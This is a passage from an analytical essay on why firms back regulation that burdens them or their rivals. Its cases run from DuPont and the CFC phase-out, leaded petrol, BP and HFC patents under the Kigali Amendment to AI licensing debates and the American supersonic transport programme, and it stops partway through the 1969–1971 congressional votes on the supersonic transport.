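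They disagreed again over a complete phase-out, which DuPont endorsed in March 1988. Hoechst, the biggest producer in Germany, was the first large European producer to follow. In December 1988 a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, and Hoechst responded by accepting an eventual phase-out. In April 1989 Hoechst and Solvay, the only other producer in Germany, set 1995 as their target. Both asked their government to seek equally strict rules across Europe, so that competitors elsewhere would bear the same costs.

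Hoechst had little to lose by giving up CFCs, which brought in about DM 200 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of its turnover, and it was already moving out of cheap bulk chemicals. Falkner points out that Hoechst had decided to leave the CFC business before environmental groups' campaign against it peaked in the summer of 1989. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, at 2 per cent of revenue in 1987. Having so little revenue at stake made it easier for both companies to change sides, but it cannot explain the timing.

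European producers were meanwhile losing the aerosol customers that had set them apart from the Americans. After the treaty, Johnson Wax and another spray maker, Talbec, began to advertise "ozone friendly" products. Other spray makers felt they could no longer defend using the HCFCs that chemical companies were offering. Within about two years the European spray industry had switched to hydrocarbons, which proved cheaper than HCFCs. As the aerosol market disappeared, European producers had less reason to hold out for it, as had happened in America a decade earlier.

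By 1990 the two sides had changed places. At talks in London to revise the treaty, the European Community proposed to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. Falkner attributes the difference largely to the companies. Hoechst was ready to move early, which weakened the position of the more cautious ICI and Atochem, while DuPont doubted that a complete phase-out by 1997 was possible. Governments settled on 2000.

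A similar reversal followed over HCFCs. DuPont and Atochem had expanded their HCFC production, whereas ICI put more of its effort into HFCs, which contain no chlorine. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted HCFCs phased out early, while the United States and France defended them. Whether a company appeared as a leader or a laggard seems to have depended more on which chemicals it planned to sell than on its general attitude to the environment.

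### What a defecting leader changes

A defecting leader is a dominant firm or state that supports a restriction while its peers still oppose it. Its support makes compliance look feasible. In 1987 CFC producers and users maintained that a complete phase-out was technically and economically impossible. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, took DuPont's announcement the following March as an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. DuPont still lacked substitutes for important uses, so the signal was stronger than the chemistry justified. But regulators now had reason to doubt smaller producers that said they could not stop making CFCs.

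The leader's departure also weakens the trade association, which can no longer speak for the whole industry. Falkner credits DuPont with single-handedly destroying the industry's united front in 1986. But in Maxwell and Briscoe's account, DuPont worked to bring the main American association of CFC producers and users with it, and waited for that group to announce its change of position first. DuPont's break in 1986 was therefore with the Europeans. In 1988 it did act alone, which alarmed customers who had been its political allies for over a decade.

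DuPont was unusually willing to risk this kind of quarrel. In 1980 it had broken with the Chemical Manufacturers Association to back a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. Irving Shapiro, DuPont's chairman at the time, thought industry got better laws by helping to write them than by fighting them to the end.

With the industry split and compliance apparently feasible, regulation becomes more likely for the remaining firms, and refusal is worth less to them.

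A leading firm that is also the main supplier can force its customers to change too, sometimes faster than a government likes. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, when American carmakers were only starting to introduce air conditioners that used a substitute. About 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for servicing. The carmakers lobbied for help, and the US government asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

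### A five-firm example

How many firms follow a leader depends on how many others each firm needs to see join first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described models in which people join an action once enough others have joined, and the same reasoning works for firms. In a hypothetical industry of five firms, A to E, each firm has a threshold, the number of other firms that must support a restriction before it will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, firm A supports the restriction without waiting for anyone. B joins because it needs only one supporter, C joins because there are now two, and D and E follow in turn.

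If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4. A moves as before, but no one follows, because B and C each need two supporters and D and E need even more. Someone who interviewed the managers of both industries would hardly notice a difference, yet every firm in the first industry ends up supporting restriction, while only A does in the second. A little outside help can matter just as much. If a payment or a new scientific finding leads B to join A, C has its two supporters and the rest follow.

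The inequality may explain such thresholds. Suppose that the chance of an imposed rule is 0.2 when no firm supports one, and rises by 0.15 with each supporter. B earns 100 if nothing changes and 20 under an imposed rule. Once A supports a rule, the chance is 0.35, and refusal is worth 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 20 = 72 to B. B joins if consent is worth 72. If consent is worth 71, B waits for another firm to join first and none does, so a difference of 1 in B's payoff determines what four firms do.

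Nobody can observe firms' real thresholds in advance, and some firms may respond in the opposite direction, because a company that keeps selling can pick up the customers of those that stop. Firms that move one after another can also be mistaken for a cascade. Hoechst moved nine months after DuPont, but it had its own country's parliament to worry about, and both companies had seen the same evidence of ozone loss. The European spray makers are a better example of a cascade, since the later firms apparently moved because of their competitors' advertising.

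### Leaded petrol in the United States

Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to prevent knocking, a form of uneven burning that limits an engine's power. Researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered the additive's effect in 1921, and in 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company to sell it, which became the Ethyl Corporation. They sold Ethyl in 1962, so by 1970 GM no longer profited from selling the additive.

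In January 1970 GM's president, Edward Cole, called for lead-free petrol. Pressure to control exhaust fumes was growing, and at the end of that year Congress required new cars to cut their main pollutants by about 90 per cent by the mid-1970s. GM's solution was the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases on a surface coated with platinum or similar metals. Lead covers that surface and stops it working, so GM could sell cars with converters only if drivers could buy unleaded petrol wherever they went. From the 1971 models onwards, GM redesigned its engines to run on this fuel, which made them somewhat less powerful. In 1973 the EPA ordered larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from July 1974, and most 1975 models had converters.

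Ethyl relied heavily on sales of lead additives, and a converter that required unleaded fuel would gradually eliminate demand for them. The EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol, this time to protect people's health. Ethyl and other manufacturers of lead additives, including DuPont, challenged that rule in court. A federal appeals court upheld it by five votes to four in Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976). The EPA cut the permitted amount by about 90 per cent in 1985, and a ban on lead in fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

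The industry was divided along the supply chain, between Ethyl, which made the lead additive, and GM, whose customers burned it. Ethyl did not follow GM, and regulators did not need it to. Under the definitions used here, Ethyl was defeated. GM gave up little, since it wanted a restriction on another company's product so that it could comply with a rule on its own cars. Carmakers were meanwhile asking for more time to meet that rule. GM needed unleaded petrol to be available, but it did not need lead to be removed from the petrol that older cars used. To restrict lead in that petrol, the EPA had to rely on the health evidence and win in court.

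### BP's break with the oil industry

In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that the possibility of dangerous climate change was serious enough to justify action before the science was conclusive. BP had already left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against limits on greenhouse gases. In 1998 it promised to cut emissions from its own operations to 10 per cent below their 1990 level by 2010, and it met the target about eight years early.

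Shell also left the coalition in 1998, and Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and GM had followed by the spring of 2000. The coalition closed in 2002, but President George W. Bush had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, in 2001. According to official notes cited by Kennard, an under-secretary of state was to thank the coalition for its involvement and confirm that the president had acted partly on its advice. Kennard found no evidence of significant pressure from firms in favour of the treaty. BP and the companies that followed it had weakened the coalition but had not become an effective lobby for regulation.

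BP's position differed from DuPont's in ways that probably explain this. BP did not dominate its industry, and the larger ExxonMobil remained opposed. It also had no product that could replace oil and gas at a similar profit. Its promise covered emissions from its own wells and refineries, which are far smaller than those from the fuel its customers burn. Maxwell and Briscoe had warned in 1997 that climate policy would lack the favourable politics of the ozone case, because its costs would fall on a concentrated group of firms.

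BP tried again in the late 2000s, when federal regulation looked likely. It joined the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies and environmental organisations whose proposals became the model for the 2009 climate bill. Vormedal and Meckling classify its support as strategic. BP and other large emitters in the group wanted free permits and opposed auctioning them. BP also stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, which was working against the bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill but the Senate did not, and BP left the partnership in February 2010.

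Companies in the same industry defected more successfully over methane regulation. When the Trump administration moved to repeal the federal limits, 12 companies publicly defended federal regulation, starting with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. An executive told Drahos that the dispute "almost broke up API", the American Petroleum Institute. Controlling methane had become fairly cheap for large companies, partly because they can sell the gas they capture. Investors were also pressing them. In 2015 a group with $100 billion in assets wrote to oil and gas companies about methane, and by August 2019 investors with over $5.5 trillion were asking them to support federal rules.

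The Petroleum Institute came to support federal methane regulation in 2021. By then the Biden administration was in office, the legal challenges to methane rules had ended, and Congress could restore the limits by a simple majority. The association wanted influence over rules it could no longer stop. The rest of the industry may therefore have been responding to the government more than to the defectors. Even the defectors had endorsed federal regulation without committing to any particular level of strictness.

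BP's broader commitments did not last. In 2020 it pledged to reduce its oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030. It cut the target to 25 per cent in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, when it raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. DuPont's new plants had given it a financial reason to want the restriction on CFCs to continue, but BP's most profitable business was still the one it had promised to shrink. BP could return to that business whenever its investors lost patience.

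## Supporting rules that burden rivals: from refrigerant patents to AI licensing

In the next round of refrigerant regulation, DuPont and the American manufacturer Honeywell had a product that the rules would make more valuable, and they owned most of the patents on it. BP had no such product to gain from limits on oil. A firm in DuPont and Honeywell's position may support a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself, a strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs. Critics now accuse AI companies of doing the same when they ask for licensing, and usually call it regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

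### Capture, rivals' costs and moral allies

Governments can tax, forbid people to enter a trade and fix prices. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries try to use these powers for themselves, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want cash, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitutes, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to cash, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. American quotas on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although refiners would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only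 one.

Most discussions of regulatory capture start from Stigler's article, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. An essay on ProMarket, an economics website, objects that the words "as a rule" claim too much. That seems fair, since Ethyl and other firms have fought rules to the end and lost. Stigler also did not think that the largest firms always win, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest American refineries, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, against 3.8 per cent for the largest.

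*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the mechanism in Kennard's model and compares it with a price war. A firm that cuts prices to ruin its competitors loses money first and may never get it back. A firm that raises their costs gains at once, even if no competitor closes. A compulsory product standard can give a dominant firm this advantage if the firm already meets it.

Their model has one dominant firm and a group of small competitors. The dominant firm is sure to gain when

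ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)

where

- ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit;
- ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost;
- σ is the dominant firm's share of the market;
- ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent;
- εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms raise their output when the price rises by 1 per cent.

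Suppose ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 1.25. A firm with 60 per cent of the market gains if the rule adds more than twice as much to its competitors' costs as to its own. A firm with 90 per cent gains only if the rule adds more than five times as much, because such small competitors have little effect on the price. A dominant firm therefore has less to gain from burdening its present competitors, though it may still want to keep out future ones.

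In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalls reviewing proposed federal regulations for a White House council in the 1970s and being surprised that industry representatives were occasionally afraid economists would get rid of a costly rule. Yandle compares them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and benefit when the law closes bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same law on moral grounds, which politicians can cite openly while the bootleggers profit.

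These accounts differ in what they require. In Stigler's, a whole industry can gain at its customers' expense. Salop and Scheffman's model requires a loser inside the industry, but it doesn't require anyone to believe in the rule. Yandle's alliance requires people who believe in the rule and a public concern serious enough to get the law passed. The CFC phase-out looks most like Yandle's case, because environmental groups campaigned for it and DuPont expected to sell the replacements.

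### What a fixed cost does to small firms

The complaint AI companies hear most often is about fixed costs. If a safety rule costs every firm $10 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 billion and 50 per cent for a firm with sales of $20 million. If both firms earned a profit of 10 per cent on sales before the rule, the large firm's profit falls from $100 million to $90 million, while the small firm's profit of $2 million becomes a loss of $8 million.

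The small firm will probably close, but the large one has not gained yet. To earn back its $10 million at the same margin, it needs another $100 million in sales, so five such small firms would have to close and lose all their customers to it. For the large firm, the rule is a poor investment if the small firms were never going to grow, but it may be a very good one if one of them would have become a serious competitor.

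An exemption for small firms reverses the effect. If the rule covers only firms with sales above $500 million, the large firm pays $10 million and the small firm pays nothing.

### The patented successors to HFCs

The HFCs that replaced CFCs and HCFCs in most refrigerators and air conditioners are potent greenhouse gases. R-404A, one of DuPont's blends, has a global warming potential 3,922 times that of carbon dioxide. By 2016 global HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Honeywell and DuPont had meanwhile developed hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), many of which have global warming potentials below 10.

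Cars were the first big market. A European directive required all new cars to use a refrigerant with a low warming potential by 2017, and in 2010 Honeywell and DuPont agreed to cooperate on producing HFO-1234yf. Its warming potential is 4, about 1/350 that of HFC-134a, which DuPont had brought out to replace Freon. The law firm McGuireWoods (2014) noted that HFO-1234yf was then the only refrigerant on sale that complied with the directive, and that carmakers could buy it only from Honeywell and DuPont.

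The European Commission objected that year that the two companies' cooperation might have limited the refrigerant's supply and technical development. It had already dropped a suspicion that Honeywell had carried out a "patent ambush" by misleading the car industry while carmakers were choosing a refrigerant. Honeywell (2014) replied that the development was expensive and risky, and that working together had made the product available before the deadline. The Commission eventually closed the case, as Cooling Post's *EC ends R1234yf antitrust investigation* reported. The US Federal Trade Commission ended its own inquiry in August 2017.

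DuPont spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours in 2015, and Honeywell's later became Solstice Advanced Materials. These two companies hold the vast majority of patents on HFO-1234yf, according to Cooling Post's *Solstice fends off 1234yf patent challenge*. Competitors have challenged these patents for years. CHEManager (2017) traces the dispute with Arkema, a French company descended from Atochem, to a suit Honeywell brought in Germany in 2009. Arkema lost a challenge in China in 2021, but in October 2025 it persuaded the European Patent Office to revoke a Honeywell patent on a manufacturing process (*T 1940/23*, 2025).

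Results were also mixed in 2026. In February, Solstice (2026) announced that the same office had upheld another process patent that two Chinese companies had challenged. In March, the office found that a Chemours patent on refrigerant mixtures lacked an inventive step. Climate Control News' *Ruling protects HFO-1234yf* reports that Chemours expects its remaining protection to last into the mid-2030s. Patents do little to explain why DuPont gave up CFCs, but they gave Honeywell and DuPont a clear reason to want HFCs phased out.

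### Support for Kigali and the AIM Act

In October 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. Under the Kigali Amendment, rich countries must cut their production and use by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent in the following decade. American refrigerant companies supported it. In June 2018 an alliance that included Chemours, Honeywell and the Japanese manufacturer Daikin asked President Donald Trump to send the amendment to the Senate. In its letter, quoted in The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA*, the alliance promised "a head-start for American industry in the global race" to supply new products.

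Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, and the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022. The Act requires American production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons to fall 85 per cent below their 2011–2013 level by 2036. In its *Petition for Reconsideration* (2024), Chemours said it had supported the Act, the amendment and most of the EPA's rules under the Act. It was contesting provisions that it said exempted components filled with refrigerant abroad.

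Under the AIM Act, a company may make or import HFCs only if it holds allowances. The EPA allocates these by past market share, and companies can trade them. Producers had wanted this system, which resembles the quotas that Stigler described. HARDI and PHCC's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), from two associations of distributors and contractors, cites Chemours's argument that 30 years of ozone regulation had worked the same way. Allowance holders also keep the extra revenue when prices rise as the cap falls, because Congress did not tax HFCs as it had CFCs. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, described the pattern in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*: "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

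Choice Refrigerants, a small Georgia company, asked the Supreme Court to strike the system down, arguing that Congress had given the EPA too much discretion. Twenty-one states backed the company (Kurt, 2026, *21 States, Other Prominent Parties, File SCOTUS Briefs in 'Choice Refrigerants' Case*). The alliance that had written to Trump took the EPA's side. So did HARDI and PHCC, which warned that without a cap, cheap imported HFCs would undercut American firms that had spent billions on new plant and equipment. The Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026 (The Climate Litigation Database, *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*).

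### Chemours and the cheaper coolants

Like HFOs, propane, isobutane, ammonia and carbon dioxide can replace HFCs as refrigerants. Their warming potentials range from zero to about four. Nobody owns a patent on the substances themselves, and they cost less than HFOs, though some of the equipment that uses them is more expensive.

In May 2017 Chemours's chief executive, Mark Vergnano, met Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, according to government records obtained by the Sierra Club and reported by The Intercept. Chemours had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs and wanted the agency to approve them quickly. It also asked the agency to protect that investment and ensure a "level playing field" with what it called "so called 'natural' refrigerants". In a letter, Chemours conceded that these might be better for some uses but warned of poor energy performance, higher operating costs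 and severe safety risks. Natural refrigerants such as propane and isobutane are flammable, but so are HFOs, and Keilly Witman, a refrigeration consultant who had worked at the EPA, thought Chemours greatly exaggerated the danger.

Chemours was asking for what Stigler called help against substitutes. His example was butter producers who want the state to suppress margarine. The company supported a limit on HFCs, which favoured its new product, but it also sought protection from coolants that would have reduced warming at least as much. The lobbying did not keep those coolants out, and in 2018 the EPA cleared the way for isobutane and propane in household refrigerators, where other countries had used them since the 1990s.

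### Whether the climate gained

The phase-down has begun to work. *Rwanda* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2026. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and the Ozone Secretariat found that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. It estimates that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have grown from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It projects that the cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

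The gain is smaller where companies replace HFCs with blends that still contain them. Chemours's XP40, a blend for supermarkets and ice rinks, has a warming potential of 1,282. Replacing R-404A with XP40 cuts the warming from each kilogram a supermarket leaks by 67 per cent, while switching to carbon dioxide cuts it by more than 99 per cent. A full comparison would also count the electricity each system uses. In cars, carbon dioxide has little advantage on warming, because HFO-1234yf's potential is only 4. But HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water and is hard to remove, and a report for Norway's environment agency recommended phasing out HFOs for that reason.

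American policy has recently moved towards the blends. A 2023 EPA rule limited new supermarket systems to refrigerants with a warming potential of 150 or 300, depending on the system. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), issued in May, raised the limit to 1,400 until 2032, which allows XP40. It also eased the requirements for cold stores and semiconductor makers. The agency estimates savings of $976 million over 25 years but concedes that demand for HFCs, their price and emissions may all rise. HARDI opposed the change for refrigeration because it would raise demand for HFCs while the supply was shrinking, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule in court in July (NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026)). The overall cap on HFCs is 60 per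 cent of the historical baseline and is due to fall to 30 per cent in 2029.

Both the climate and the patent holders gained. The companies' interests made the treaty easier to pass and the American law easier to defend, but probably made the choice of replacements somewhat worse.

### AI licensing and its size thresholds

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI models above some level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. Altman added that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. Many critics still suspected that OpenAI, which had a large lead, wanted to make it harder for others to catch up.

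Whether they were right depends largely on who would need a licence. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and of modified versions on which a developer had spent more than $10 million. These developers would have needed safety plans, a way to shut their models down and yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A narrower law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 53, uses the same computing threshold but applies its strictest requirements, such as publishing a detailed safety framework, only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

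With thresholds like these, a fixed compliance cost of $10 million would be at most 10 per cent of the cost of training a model that SB 1047 covered, and at most 2 per cent of revenue for a company that bears SB 53's full duties. The firm with $20 million in sales would escape those duties even if investors gave it enough money to train a very large model.

The proposals of 2026 are more demanding. In July, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared plans by Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards, but only for the most powerful models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, and by the end of November he was also asking Congress to consider mandatory audits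 and a power to stop training.

In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) found similar differences among five companies. Google preferred that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. OpenAI wanted a stronger federal testing centre but had not said whether the centre should be able to halt a release. Meta rejected any review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead.

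### The charge of capture and the replies

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models. Sacks wrote that these requirements would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. Some competitors, including the Canadian developer Cohere, have also objected.

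The economic argument is correct for any rule that covers those small models, but the 2026 plans mostly do not cover them. The companies' defenders can also reply that the rules would restrict the proposers most. A power to block releases would affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google long before it affected a start-up, and one blocked release could cost a leading developer far more than any audit.

These replies are good but incomplete. A leading laboratory has most reason to fear a well-funded challenger about to cross the threshold, and exemptions for small firms don't protect that challenger. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. And a restriction that binds the leaders can still preserve their lead if it keeps every firm in its current position. If a government ever rationed computing power for training according to past use, it would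 give established firms the same advantage as the HFC allowance system.

Developers of open models have a separate objection, which size thresholds do not address. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can withdraw it within minutes, but nobody can recall published weights. A duty to shut a model down, or to take responsibility for what others turn it into, may therefore be a small burden for companies that sell access but put open developers out of business. California's legislators partly accepted this and amended SB 1047 so that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

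Fairness to competitors conflicts with safety here. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried that smaller models, especially those users can download and customise, may have few safeguards. Rules that exempt these models are less open to the charge of capture but leave that risk in place. If the rules cover them, the risk falls, but Sacks is then largely right about the costs.

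### Telling self-serving support from sincere support

Vormedal and Meckling's distinction between sincere and strategic support does not settle this dispute, because a firm can sincerely prefer a rule that ruins its competitors. Sacks and other critics doubt that the companies would want the rule if it gave them no competitive advantage. Their doubt concerns a stronger kind of sincerity, in which a firm backs a rule because of the hazard.

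The most direct test of a company's support for a rule is whether the company would still support it without the advantage over rivals. Chemours did badly on this test in 2017, when it backed a limit on HFCs but wanted help against cheaper replacements. An AI company could pass by supporting exemptions for small firms, fees that rise with revenue and auditors whom any developer can hire. The plans of July 2026 partly pass, since they do not apply to small models.

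What a company does when a particular bill is close to passing also helps show whether its support for regulation is sincere. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year after Altman had asked for licensing, and in 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI said it objected to SB 1047 because the federal government should regulate frontier AI. That position is reasonable, but it is also convenient when Congress is not about to act. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and later endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's record is better evidence of sincerity, though neither bill would have let the government block a release in advance.

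Salop and Scheffman ask whether the conduct is profitable for the dominant firm, whether it injures rivals and whether consumers lose. Their conditions suggest a financial test. If a company would end up poorer under its own proposal, the wish to burden rivals cannot explain its support, although fear of a harsher rule still could. For refrigerants, an analyst could make a rough estimate from patents, prices and market shares. For frontier AI, nobody can estimate the result with much confidence, because the largest sums are the cost of a blocked release and the value of keeping out a competitor that may never appear.

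A company can also restrain itself at its own expense before any law requires it. Such restraint is harder to fake, but a short delay may do a firm little harm, and outsiders rarely know whether the firm had other reasons for it. All of these tests are better at detecting purely self-serving support than at proving sincerity.

### Why a mixed motive does not settle the matter

Some rules that favour large firms are worth having anyway. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford much more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business. The drug rule still protects patients from harmful medicines, even though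 it also benefits large companies.

Legislators should compare different versions of a rule. Suppose a rule prevents $200 million of harm and costs consumers $50 million, of which $20 million goes to a large firm as extra profit. The rule is worth having, whatever the firm's motive for supporting it. But if another version would prevent the same harm and cost consumers only $30 million, legislators should choose that one and expect the firm to oppose it.

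Motives are still worth knowing because they suggest which details of a rule to check. The Kigali cap restricts HFCs but does not specify a replacement, so a shop that switches to carbon dioxide complies as fully as one that buys a patented HFO. Chemours therefore shifted its lobbying to the rules on particular uses and replacements. For AI, the details to check include who pays for the body that certifies models and who writes its standards. Under Google's plan the industry would pay, and the largest developers could shape the standards around their own practices even if everyone involved wanted safer models.

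## A project its own customers doubted: the American supersonic transport

DuPont and Honeywell could support limits on refrigerants because they had a replacement to sell. Boeing fought to keep the supersonic transport (SST), but the case tests another proposed condition, doubt about the product itself. By 1971 many of the airlines that had ordered the SST doubted they could afford it.

### Federal money and a heavier aircraft

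In November 1962 Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), was citing Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, as a reason to build an American rival. Horwitch, in a history of Concorde's influence on the American programme, reports that Halaby warned President John F. Kennedy that a successful Concorde could eliminate over 50,000 American jobs and that a president might one day fly in a foreign aircraft. Kennedy announced the supersonic transport (SST) programme in June 1963, a day after Pan American took options on six Concordes. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for his proposal, had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program". *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of scientists' part in the dispute, adds that Kennedy gave three possible reasons to stop the programme: unsolved technical problems,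 poor economics and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much.

President Kennedy capped the government's contribution at $750 million. According to Bell's *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (1974), the government at first planned to pay 75 per cent of development costs, but the Johnson administration raised this to 90 per cent.

Boeing and the engine maker General Electric (GE) won the design competition on the last day of 1966. HistoryNet reports that the aircraft's estimated weight had risen from 450,000 to 675,000 pounds by 1967. Boeing gave up its heavy swing-wing design in 1968. Its fixed-wing replacement had a design weight of 750,000 pounds, more than twice the figure in Kennedy's proposal.

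The extra weight made the sonic boom worse. An aircraft flying faster than sound continuously produces a shock wave, which people in a strip tens of miles wide beneath it hear as a bang. Engineers measure the boom by the sudden rise in air pressure. Kennedy's proposal allowed 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed and 2 during acceleration, and compared 2.5 to thunder at close range. The larger aircraft was expected to produce 2 at cruising speed and 3.5 during acceleration. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the programme was "all-out for economics now".

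### Booms, airport noise and ozone

The FAA had already tested public reaction to sonic booms in 1964, when it exposed Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. Afterwards, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. But more than 15,000 people complained, almost 5,000 claimed for broken glass and plaster, and the government paid out $218,000. The SST's boom at cruise would have been about 50 per cent stronger than the test average. The FAA still continued to base many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

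In March 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it in his spare time and addressed newsletters to about 4,000 members with a machine he had built in his attic. Newspapers reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes, and his handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman considers the sonic boom the key to the opposition's victory.

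In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, raised a different objection. He told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the amount of water in part of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 per cent, which might destroy some of the ozone there. A scientific study that year tended to discount the danger to ozone but recommended monitoring, and researchers later came to suspect the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust more than the water. The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* reports that in March 1971 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who led the opposition in the Senate, charged that the SST would increase skin cancer. Chemists raised the same fear about CFCs three years later. Neither side of the SST debate could prove its case before Congress voted.

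### The reviews that Nixon set aside

President Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme soon after taking office in 1969. A committee of senior officials reported that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable. It also doubted that the SST could compete with slower jets, or that Concorde was much of a threat. The second review, by outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts and withdrawing government support. In September 1969 Nixon decided to continue because he wanted the United States to keep its world lead in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss obtained the committee's papers within months, but Garwin's report stayed secret until long after the debate ended.

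In March 1969 Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance. A year later he defended the president's decision, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." Garwin instead testified against the aircraft. He calculated that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The SST's engines would reach 125 decibels on a scale of perceived noise, against a limit of 108 for the jumbo jets. Sound power increases tenfold with every 10 decibels, so Garwin was right that the 17-decibel gap amounted to a factor of about 50. But listeners hear an increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the SST would have seemed only about three times as loud as one jumbo jet.

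### Votes in Congress, 1969 to 1971

The committee's papers had little immediate effect. In December 1969, after Reuss had obtained them, the Senate rejected Proxmire's attempt to remove the programme's funding by 58 votes to 22. The politics changed in 1970. The administration tripled its funding request, from $96 million to about $290 million, because Boeing was ready to build two prototypes. Congressional elections were due in November, and the first Earth Day, in April, had drawn attention to the environment. Laurence Moss, an engineer, united the aircraft's opponents in the Coalition Against the SST, which persuaded 15 prominent economists, as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against it.

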